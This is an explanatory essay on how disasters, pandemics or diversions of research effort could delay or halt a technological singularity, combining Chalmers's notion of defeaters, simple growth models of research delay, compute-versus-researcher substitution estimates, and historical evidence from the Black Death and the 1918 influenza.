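# How catastrophe, pandemics or a shift of scientific effort could halt or delay a technological singularity

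## Runaway progress and the condition that nothing interrupts it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway acceleration of technological progress. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence designs better artificial intelligence, which does the same in turn, until machines far exceed human ability. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958 of a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for it in 1965. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea with a book in 2005.

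Most arguments that a singularity is coming depend on the condition that nothing interrupts the research. Scientists must stay alive and interested, computer chip factories must keep running, and somebody must keep paying. A few authors state this condition, and some researchers who survey experts ask them to assume it, but many forecasts leave it out. Plagues, wars and changes of fashion have all taken people away from scientific work before. Whether such an event could stop a singularity or would only postpone it depends a good deal on which kind of singularity one means.

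### Three ideas under one name

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept mixing up three separate ideas, which he sorted into schools.

Kurzweil (2001), who belongs to the school of accelerating change, argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress keeps getting faster. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He calls the nearly vertical stretch of this growth curve the singularity, "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In his account, progress remains finite even there, though it looks infinite to people with unaided brains.

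Vinge uses "singularity" to mean the point at which minds surpass human ones and people can no longer predict what happens, because prediction would require being as clever as those minds. Vinge (2005) borrowed the idea from physics, where a singularity is a place at which the rules change and beyond which less can be known. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared our grasp of events past that point to a flatworm's grasp of opera.

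Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity". It distinguishes this from a looser sense (change so fast that its consequences are unpredictable) and from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

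Yudkowsky argued that the three ideas support each other in their mild forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. Someone who extends Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge considers unpredictable. They are also assuming that superhuman designers would work at the old human pace, which Good's mechanism rules out.

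The effect of an interruption also depends on which sense of singularity is meant. Kurzweil predicts dates from smooth curves. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and losing ten years would make a date like that wrong. Good's mechanism doesn't depend on a date, so it would still work after a lost decade as long as somebody eventually builds the first machine. Vinge's horizon is the point at which the first superhuman mind appears, so delaying that mind would delay the horizon by the same amount.

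*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, distinguishes three versions of Good's loop. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip technology, and in the third, called "full-stack", it improves chip production as well. Training a new model is the fastest of these steps, and building a new chip factory is the slowest. Once under way, a software explosion could run its course without any new factories opening. It would therefore be much less exposed to a long war or a broken supply chain than an explosion that required new factories.

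### Chalmers's argument, and the words "absent defeaters"

Chalmers broke Good's paragraph into premises so that a critic would have to say which one fails. He uses three terms. "AI", in his special sense, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human; later writers mostly use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for something close to this. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument, lightly reworded, runs:

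1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

For the first premise Chalmers offers two supports. The brain is a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And blind evolution produced human intelligence, so designers who can plan ahead should manage it faster. The second premise rests on the observation that most ways of making AI are extendible: a learning algorithm that reaches human level today can have a better version soon afterwards. (Simulating a brain is the exception. A more faithful copy of a brain is not a cleverer brain.)

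The third premise contains Good's loop and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the one that designed it, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point and no intelligence explosion happens.

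Chalmers chose loose time limits to be on the safe side, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Good had expected his machine by 2000, and Vinge in 1993 had given a window from 2005 to 2030. An event that delays research by twenty years would ruin a forecast for 2030 but leave Chalmers's conclusion intact. Centuries without interruption are a demanding assumption, and the argument relies on it mainly in the first premise, while human beings are still doing the work. If the later generations follow each other in months, as some expect, there is much less time for a war or a plague to interrupt them.

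### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He names three kinds: disasters, such as nuclear war; disinclination, where people or the machines themselves don't want to take the next step; and active prevention, where somebody stops the work by law, money or force.

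The list rests on Chalmers's assumption that whoever has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A capacity might therefore go unused because of *situational* defeaters, which include disasters and shortages of resources such as energy, or *motivational* defeaters, which include disinclination and active prevention. Either kind could occur on the way to AI, between AI and AI+, or later, when a machine might judge that building its own successor is against its interests.

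Some cases fit easily. If AI researchers lose interest and go off to study proteins, that is disinclination, and motivational. (A few of them leaving is hardly a defeater at all. The capacity goes unused only if nearly everybody leaves, or if the ones who leave are irreplaceable.)

Conscription is harder to classify as situational or motivational. A government at war might draft its AI researchers to design missiles when they would rather continue their old work. Circumstances prevent them from doing so, so the case seems situational. But Chalmers classes active prevention as motivational, even when a state uses military means against willing researchers, so the motivation he has in mind must be that of society as a whole. By that standard, conscription is motivational too, because the country could do AI research but prefers missiles. One could reply that the war itself is the unfavourable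 circumstance, which would make the case situational again. The classification depends on whether one considers the researchers or the state, and Chalmers's text doesn't specify which to use.

For estimating consequences, it is more useful to ask whether the capacity for research survives. A diversion of effort moves people or money to other work but leaves that capacity intact. An AI researcher who has switched to biology or been conscripted into a missile factory keeps their knowledge and could return. An interruption in the fuller sense removes people, equipment, money or knowledge from research, sometimes permanently, as when an epidemic kills those same scientists. Whether either one delays or halts the singularity is a separate question. A delay means the singularity comes later than it otherwise would have, while a halt means progress stops or reverses and never reaches the threshold.

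Chalmers is careful not to define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity. Had he done so, his conclusion would have been that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, and the same holds of rain tomorrow or a third term for any president. The definition is narrower. It covers only cases in which the capacity exists and goes unused. If returns diminish in the way described above, then nobody has the capacity to set off an explosion in the first place, and the third premise is simply false. Chalmers calls this a structural obstacle. He recognises a correlation obstacle as well, in which machines do improve themselves without limit, but at something like programming that brings no other interesting ability with it. So a critic who thinks the explosion would fizzle has to attack the premises, and can't shelter behind the words "absent defeaters". Neither can a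 defender. (The border is blurred in places, as Chalmers admits. A shortage of energy might count as a bad circumstance or as a missing capacity.)

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the explosion would fail even if nobody interfered. He argues that the growth it requires is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find; the chip industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by adding labour and capital while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. A single bottleneck can delay the whole process, since an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous still runs only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms impose physical limits. And exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in results such as chess ratings or weather prediction. Vinge also imagined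 a failure without interference, although he thought this unlikely. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to write software that can exploit better hardware, so demand for better hardware disappears and Moore's law ends with no physical barrier near. His 2005 talk lists this separately from the possibility that "catastrophe intervenes".

One of Thorstad's objections bears on interruptions. If chips improved steadily only because research effort kept growing, then even an event that froze that effort at its current level would slow their improvement.

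Chalmers thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. He considered motivational ones the most likely, but said he could not exclude a global war that stopped technological progress entirely. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity before a singularity, Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply*, "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy with the limited conclusion. That is logically fair, but it leaves the condition that nothing interrupts progress undefended. A defence has to come from people who think progress is very hard to interrupt.

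### The smooth curve

The best-known evidence is Kurzweil's chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It plots how many calculations per second each gave for $1,000 in constant dollars, using a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points rise steadily through five technologies, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. By Kurzweil's account, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over and the overall trend continues. Kurzweil found it remarkable that such chaotic competition produced such smooth trends.

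The chart's admirers claim that the wars left no mark on it. In *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson told an audience at Stanford that the Depression, both world wars and all the recessions had no meaningful impact on the trajectory. The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) makes the same claim and describes the pace of innovation as "exogenous to the economy", meaning that it doesn't depend on economic conditions. Kurzweil's own claim is about slumps. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he treats the Depression as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway.

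The evidence is real, but it can't show as much as this. Kurzweil published the formula that he fitted to his machines. With S for calculations per second per $1,000 and Y for the year, it is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

which gives 10^−5 in 1900 and about 10^9.4 in 2000, a rise of more than fourteen powers of ten. Now suppose that all progress in computing had stopped dead from 1940 to 1945. At the end of the pause, $1,000 would have bought about a quarter of the computing that the formula gives for that year. On a chart twenty centimetres tall, the point would sit less than a centimetre too low. There are 49 machines for a whole century, roughly one every two years, so the pause would also have cost the chart two or three dots. Few readers would notice. Yet if the five years were never made up, buyers in 2000 would have been getting about a sixteenth of the computing for their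 money. A chart with this scale is a good instrument for ruling out a lost half-century and a poor one for ruling out a lost five years, and five years is a long time to somebody forecasting a singularity for a particular decade.

Kurzweil fitted his curve to a century that included wars, and there is also no war-free version of that century to compare it with. The wars may have delayed computing by killing engineers and closing laboratories, and they may have sped it up through military funding (one of his 49 machines broke codes in the Second World War). The curve already includes any such effects.

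A bigger gap in the evidence is that it includes no very large shocks. The world wars and the influenza of 1918 each killed at most a few per cent of the people then alive. No event between 1900 and 2000 killed even a tenth of humanity, so we can't infer from that record what such an event would do. Vinge looked further back, drawing a diagram of technology against population over tens of thousands of years, on which even the Black Death makes "barely a nick". But setbacks lasting centuries are invisible on that scale, as setbacks lasting years are on Kurzweil's. Vinge himself allowed that "maybe we haven't seen the whole story", and one of the futures he sketched in the same talk is a cycle of disasters and recoveries.

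Finally, the chart tracks only hardware. Kurzweil agreed that computing capacity is necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence. Chalmers went further, arguing in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so extrapolating from hardware was a bad way to predict dates. We can't tell from a smooth trend in the price of computing whether work on those algorithms could lapse for twenty years.

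### Somebody else will do it

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) offered a more abstract reason for confidence, which he named the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. That would include superintelligence, if it is such a capability.

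The conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or people might continue research forever without happening to develop it. But if the conjecture holds, most diversions of research effort would delay a technology without preventing it. Bostrom grants that moving research money from one field to another changes how soon a capability arrives. He argues that the neglected capability still arrives, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, if all AI researchers moved into biology for thirty years, they would delay a singularity, but whoever took up AI again would have better instruments and computers.

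The conjecture gives no timetable, so it offers no reassurance about the date. It also assumes that development does not effectively cease, which is the point in question here. Bostrom notes that a person can accept the conjecture and still believe that development will effectively cease at some point. Human extinction would clearly end it, as would a collapse from which research never restarted. Anything less would have to stop serious science almost everywhere. If even one large country continued it, development would not have effectively ceased, whatever had happened to the others.

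This is why the most common reply to any story about lost researchers is that other people fill the gap. Jurvetson remarked that companies "may have come and gone" while the long curve kept rising. Rivalry strengthens the point. When Chalmers talked with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. The same reasoning applies if a country loses interest or a leading laboratory goes bankrupt, since competitors have good reason to hire the laboratory's staff.

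The reply is a good one when the loss is local, but it depends on someone outside the loss having the knowledge, machines and money to carry on. The Depression mostly removed customers and credit, and engineers, designs and factory buildings were still there when the money came back. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though it struck nearly every firm at once and the curve still rose. A severe enough pandemic would also remove engineers, and from all the competitors in the same months. Other people may be able to replace them, but they would have to be trained first, and the plant they need may have to be restarted or rebuilt before they can use that training.

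## How an interruption turns into a delay

A two-year interruption to research may delay a singularity by two months or by the full two years, depending on when it comes and how research recovers. If research grows more slowly from then on, the delay can be much longer than two years. A small model can illustrate this, using round numbers that don't describe any real laboratory. It leaves aside how likely an interruption is.

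Suppose that research effort (the labour, computing power and money spent on research) grows by a steady percentage, so that effort in year t is e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and effort in year 0 counts as 1. A singularity begins once the effort accumulated since year 0 reaches some threshold. Without interruptions this happens in year T, so the threshold must be

(e^(gT) − 1)/g

If g = 0.2, effort doubles about every three and a half years. With T = 10, the threshold is then about 32 units, where one unit is a year's work at the year-0 level. Work in the last two years supplies 12 of those units.

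The idea of a fixed threshold may look arbitrary, but it follows from a standard model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. In a common form of the model,

dA/dt = N^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers, and λ and β are constants. For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. A positive β means that each further percentage of improvement takes more work than the last. Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) and adding up over time shows that A^β/β grows by the accumulated total of N^λ. So reaching any given level of technology takes a fixed amount of accumulated research, and β only affects how large that amount is. The exponent λ can stay at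 1 for now.

### Four kinds of loss

If all research stops for d years and then resumes at the level where it left off, every later advance comes d years late, including the singularity. The delay is the same no matter when the stop happens.

A temporary loss is cheaper if effort afterwards returns to the path it would have followed anyway. Suppose a share f of effort disappears for d years from year t0. The lost effort is

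L = f × (e^(g(t0+d)) − e^(g·t0))/g

Researchers have to make this up after year T, when effort is larger than ever before, and the delay is

ln(1 + gL·e^(−gT))/g

If half of all effort disappears for two years, the delay is about two months when the loss begins in year 0 and about nine months when it begins in year 8, because total effort is five times as large by then.

The length of the delay depends at least as much on how research recovers as on how much is lost. If effort stops completely from year 0 to year 2 and then jumps back to its old path, the delay is less than four months. If effort resumes where it left off, the delay is two years. Kurzweil's claim that the economy "snaps back" after a slump describes the first kind of recovery. But to recover that way after a complete two-year stop, research would have to restart with about 50% more effort than it had when it stopped, so somebody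 must have kept training researchers and building computers in the meantime.

In a permanent loss, a share f of effort disappears for good and the rest keeps growing at the old rate, g. Effort then reaches each level ln(1/(1−f))/g years late, which is 3.5 years for a loss of half. The resulting delay can be no longer than this, because work finished before the loss still counts. It is about three years if the loss comes in year 0 and 17 months if it comes in year 8. A permanent loss therefore causes a longer delay the earlier it comes, which is the opposite of a temporary loss.

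A lasting fall in the growth rate causes the longest delay, provided the threshold is still some way off. If growth halves from 0.2 to 0.1 in year 0, a singularity due in year 10 comes more than four years late, even though no researchers are lost that day. If it was due in year 20, the delay rises to 13 years, while a permanent loss of half of all effort would still delay it by less than 3.5 years. If effort stops growing in year 0, accumulating 32 units takes 32 years instead of ten.

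| What happens to research effort (g = 0.2, T = 10) | Delay if it starts in year 0 | Delay if it starts in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for two years, then resumes where it left off | 2 years | 2 years |
| Falls by half for two years, then returns to its old path | 2 months | 9 months |
| Falls by half for good, then grows at the old rate | 3 years 1 month | 1 year 5 months |
| Grows at half the old rate for good | 4 years 4 months | 2 months |

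At other growth rates, permanently losing half of all effort delays progress by at most one doubling time. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. At that pace, losing half could delay progress by up to 13 years. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, the same loss would cause a delay of at most seven months.

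Rapid growth also exposes a weakness of the model. If effort triples every year, losing half of it during the first two of the ten years delays the singularity by about half an hour. This result isn't credible, because the formula treats a year's work now as interchangeable with the same amount of work in ten years, but early work trains the later researchers and persuades investors to buy the later chips. An early loss that disrupts the training or the investment therefore lowers the growth rate. The model also assumes that people never forget what they have learned, so it can't describe a collapse that reverses technological progress.

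### Why slower growth costs so much

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that research effort was rising and productivity was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress in many areas, as with chips, would therefore slow if research effort merely stopped growing.

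*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50 per cent reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

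They then use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can finish a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because more of the progress needed falls in the slow period, just as halving the growth rate caused a longer delay when the threshold was 20 years away. The size of the delays is more useful here than the dates, which depend on a trend that ends in 2025.

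The forecast assumes that computing power for experiments is the only input to better algorithms, so neither human nor AI researchers count. Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out a singularity driven by software alone. They tested another part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in computing power. The horizon rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't regard two families as decisive.

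The growth of inputs could slow without a catastrophe. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for their research largely with outside investment, so a change in investors' expectations could slow that growth. They also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Diminishing returns to researchers

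So far we have assumed that two researchers achieve exactly twice as much as one, but they usually achieve less because they duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and the exponent λ in Jones's equation measures it. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, when λ is less than 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, the rate is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so losing half of them cuts it by 29 per cent and losing three-quarters cuts it by half.

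This shortens the delay from a late temporary loss. With λ at 0.5 and the uninterrupted date still at year 10, losing half of all researchers in years 8 and 9 delays the singularity by about six months instead of nine. The limit on the delay from a permanent loss stays at 3.5 years, because each missing researcher matters less but so does each new recruit who helps make up the shortfall, and the two effects cancel.

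Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks a constant λ still overstates how much adding researchers can help, since it implies that enough of them could make technology advance at any speed. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. The available tools and methods of coordination limit how many researchers can work usefully at any moment.

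The limit on how many researchers a field can use at once affects recovery more than loss. Losing a few researchers would barely slow a field that had more than it could use, but Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so most losses would slow research. A country that tried to catch up after a five-year interruption by hiring twice as many researchers might find that it couldn't divide the work among them, and that each experiment still had to wait for the results of the last.

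### Whether computing power can replace people

AI research needs both people and computing power, and an interruption may reduce one much more than the other. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, a small loss of any input reduces research effort by roughly the percentage lost multiplied by that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models, so losing 3 per cent of the researchers would reduce effort by about 1 per cent.

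The effect of a large loss depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and any surplus of either is useless. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by examining how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased their use of computing per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024.

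The two estimates of σ contradict each other. Counting raw computing power gave 2.58, which would mean the two inputs replace each other easily. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gave −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Those answers imply very different losses in a severe interruption. Suppose researchers account for a third of spending, and nine-tenths of them disappear while every computer keeps running. Research effort falls by 38 per cent if σ is 2.58 and by 90 per cent if σ is 0, because in the second case the remaining researchers can't make use of most of the computers.

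I put little weight on either estimate. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For all of them, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but the difference is too large to ignore. The idea behind the second answer is still plausible. As models grow, a realistic experiment needs more computing power, and better ideas may not be a substitute for running it.

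If chips and researchers cannot replace each other, the scarcer of the two limits progress. When chips are scarcer and some researchers are already waiting for them, an epidemic that kills a few researchers slows progress very little, while a war that destroys data centres has its full effect. The reverse holds when researchers are scarcer. If the two were in balance beforehand, losing half of both slows progress no more than losing half of one.

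The timing differs too, because researchers' work stops as soon as they die, whereas closing chip factories stops the growth of computing power but leaves existing chips running. If laboratories had expected to have 3.3 times as much computing power in a year, a year without new chips would leave them with 30 per cent of what they had planned for. If growth then resumed at its old rate, they would remain a year behind on computing power, but the research they did in the meantime would keep the overall delay below a year.

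### Before and after AI can sustain its own improvement

All these formulas assume that growth in research effort comes from outside, through hiring and buying chips. If AI systems do the research, better AI also adds to the effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion in software alone. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes diminishing returns to parallel labour among its main parameters.

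Cunningham and colleagues ask when the process becomes a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation isn't enough for this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. Their condition is that three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
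- the response of research effort to more capable AI
- the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms

They put the first at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

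Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a doubling would mean about 4 per cent per point. They also think the effect of each point is increasing.

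That safety margin is smaller than it seems. One of the estimates they list, from Anson Ho at Epoch AI, puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of the tripling raises the return to research to about 2.1, which lowers the required gain from 15 per cent per point to about 7, below the 9 per cent estimate. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. By contrast, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, the gains may soon run out.

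Before the condition holds, progress depends on outside inputs, so an interruption that stops them from growing slows it. Afterwards, progress can keep accelerating with the researchers and chips that remain, but losing some of them multiplies the time left. If progress is proportional to computing power, losing half of all computing power with a year left in the explosion stretches that year to two. The same loss with three months left adds only three months. A complete stop still delays the explosion by the full length of the stop in either case.

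Once AI does all of a laboratory's research, the death of half its scientists has little direct effect on that work, but a loss of electricity stops it.

AI could also meet this condition and later stop meeting it. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that software progress alone could then become explosive only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, and by so much that a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. They find this implausible. Trammell reaches a similar result by a different argument, finding that automation makes progress faster but does not make it accelerate indefinitely if methods of coordinating AI researchers improve too slowly. Under these conditions, continued acceleration may depend on a steady supply of new chips, and a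 long break in that supply could stop it until the factories reopen.

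## The Black Death, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19

Pandemics can cause most of these losses at the same time. They kill some researchers, keep others at home with their children, draw others into medical work and close factories. Their severity varies widely. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population from 1347 to 1351, and some historians put the share higher. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, with most estimates nearer the lower end. COVID-19 had killed about 0.2 per cent by the end of 2021, according to the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in ordinary years).

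Damage to research does not appear to have risen in proportion to deaths. If it had, the Black Death would have been around two hundred times as harmful to research as COVID-19. The evidence is very uneven, though, because no one surveyed scholars about their working hours during the Black Death.

### The Black Death

Vinge deliberately left dates off his diagram of technology against population, on which the Black Death makes "barely a nick". The diagram can therefore show a loss of technology, as a drop in the line, but not a delay, however long. If a plague killed a third of humanity, and the survivors forgot nothing but invented nothing for three hundred years while their numbers recovered, the line would move sideways to a smaller population, return along the same path and then continue as before.

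The diagram is therefore relevant only to whether Europe lost know-how as well as people, and for the most part it lost only people. In 1348 the plague halted work on a huge extension to Siena's cathedral, which the city never finished. Siena had run short of workers and money, but masons elsewhere still knew how to build on that scale. Milan began its cathedral in 1386, and Florence raised an enormous dome over its own in the 1420s and 1430s.

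Crafts survived the plague partly because many masters usually knew the same technique. If each person independently has a 40 per cent chance of dying, the chance that all ten masters of a technique in a region die is 0.4^10, or about one in ten thousand. With only two masters, it is 16 per cent. Plague spread through whole households and workshops, so deaths weren't independent and the true risk was higher, but most medieval trades had masters in many towns. Work that needs every member of a specialised team is far more fragile. On the same assumptions, a team of ten has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving intact.

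Europe had about thirty universities in 1347, and several never recovered from the loss of teachers and students to the plague. Thomas Bradwardine, an Oxford scholar who had helped to make the study of motion mathematical, became Archbishop of Canterbury in the summer of 1349 and died of plague within weeks. It is hard to say how far the plague explains the later decline of Oxford's mathematical school, since other members survived. But rulers and bishops soon founded new universities, including those at Kraków, Vienna and Heidelberg, and by 1400 Europe had more than before the plague. New College, Oxford, opened in 1379 partly to make up a shortage of educated clergy. We can't judge the quality of scholars' work from the number of institutions, but people clearly still wanted scholars and knew how to train them.

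The fall in population may still have slowed invention. *Singularity and Coordination Problems* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2021) describes a growth model by the economist Michael Kremer in which a larger population produces more new ideas, and technology determines how many people the land can feed. If the flow of ideas is proportional to population, and population falls by 40 per cent and then recovers in a straight line over 200 years, the average shortfall is 20 per cent, which adds up to 40 years' worth of ideas.

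That figure is based on the assumption that the survivors were no more inventive than their grandparents, but a popular argument is that they were more inventive. In Kremer's model, doubling the number of people on a piece of land less than doubles the food, so a country that loses half its people keeps more than half its harvest and the survivors are better off. In England wages rose so fast that the government passed laws in 1349 and 1351 to hold them at their old level, without lasting success. The historian David Herlihy argued that expensive labour encouraged people to invent ways of saving it. His best-known example is the printing press, which replaced scribes who had become expensive to hire.

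The timing weakens this example. Gutenberg was printing in about 1450, a century after the plague, and by then people had plenty of other reasons to want cheaper books. Many landlords who lacked ploughmen also turned their fields over to sheep, which was an easier way to save labour than inventing something.

Egypt is a stronger objection, because the same plague struck it about as hard. Its farming depended on canals and dykes that a large workforce had to maintain every year. Stuart Borsch, who compared Egypt with England, found that this system decayed after the plague and farm output fell with it. Egyptians still knew how to dig canals, but they no longer had enough people or organisation to keep the whole network going. A labour shortage can evidently encourage new machinery in one country and ruin existing works in another, so the fact that printing came after the plague is not enough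 to show that pandemics speed up technology.

### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza killed about 675,000 Americans, roughly two-thirds of 1 per cent of the population. It was unusually deadly for young adults, who include most junior researchers and engineers. By then, dated patent applications also provided a reasonable measure of invention.

Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues (2020), in *Lockdowns and Innovation*, used these patents to test whether closing cities during the pandemic harmed invention. For 50 large American cities, they added up the days of school closures, bans on public gatherings, and isolation or quarantine, which ranged from 28 to 170. They compared cities that had more than 90 days of restrictions with those that had fewer, before and after September 1918, when the deadliest wave began. This method, known as difference-in-differences, attributes a change to the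 restrictions only if it exceeds the change in the comparison cities over the same period. The data cover 1910 to 1926, and the 50 cities accounted for 39 per cent of American patents filed in 1910.

Cities with long restrictions produced 7.4 per cent more patents per head than one would otherwise expect (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 13.1 per cent). For an average city, which produced 27 patents a month, that is two more a month. Most of the gain came after the pandemic ended in April 1919, with no clear difference while it lasted. Yearly estimates of the gain are positive from 1919 on, but only about half are statistically distinguishable from zero.

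The result held up under many checks. The two groups of cities had followed similar trends before the pandemic, and removing any single city from the data made little difference. Thresholds from 78 to 143 days gave similar results to the 90-day cut-off. Berkes and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

Berkes and colleagues compared cities with longer and shorter restrictions during a pandemic that struck every city in the sample. Their method is designed to subtract whatever happened to the whole country in a given month, so if influenza had cut patenting by 10 per cent everywhere, the estimate would be the same. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that closures did lasting harm to invention, but almost no information about the effect of the disease itself.

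The national figures can't fill the gap, because the First World War distorts them. Patenting peaked early in 1917 and then declined, probably because the United States entered the war and moved people and materials into military production. It began to recover sharply in October and November 1918, when deaths from influenza peaked but the war was ending. Any loss from the disease was too small or too brief to prevent the rebound.

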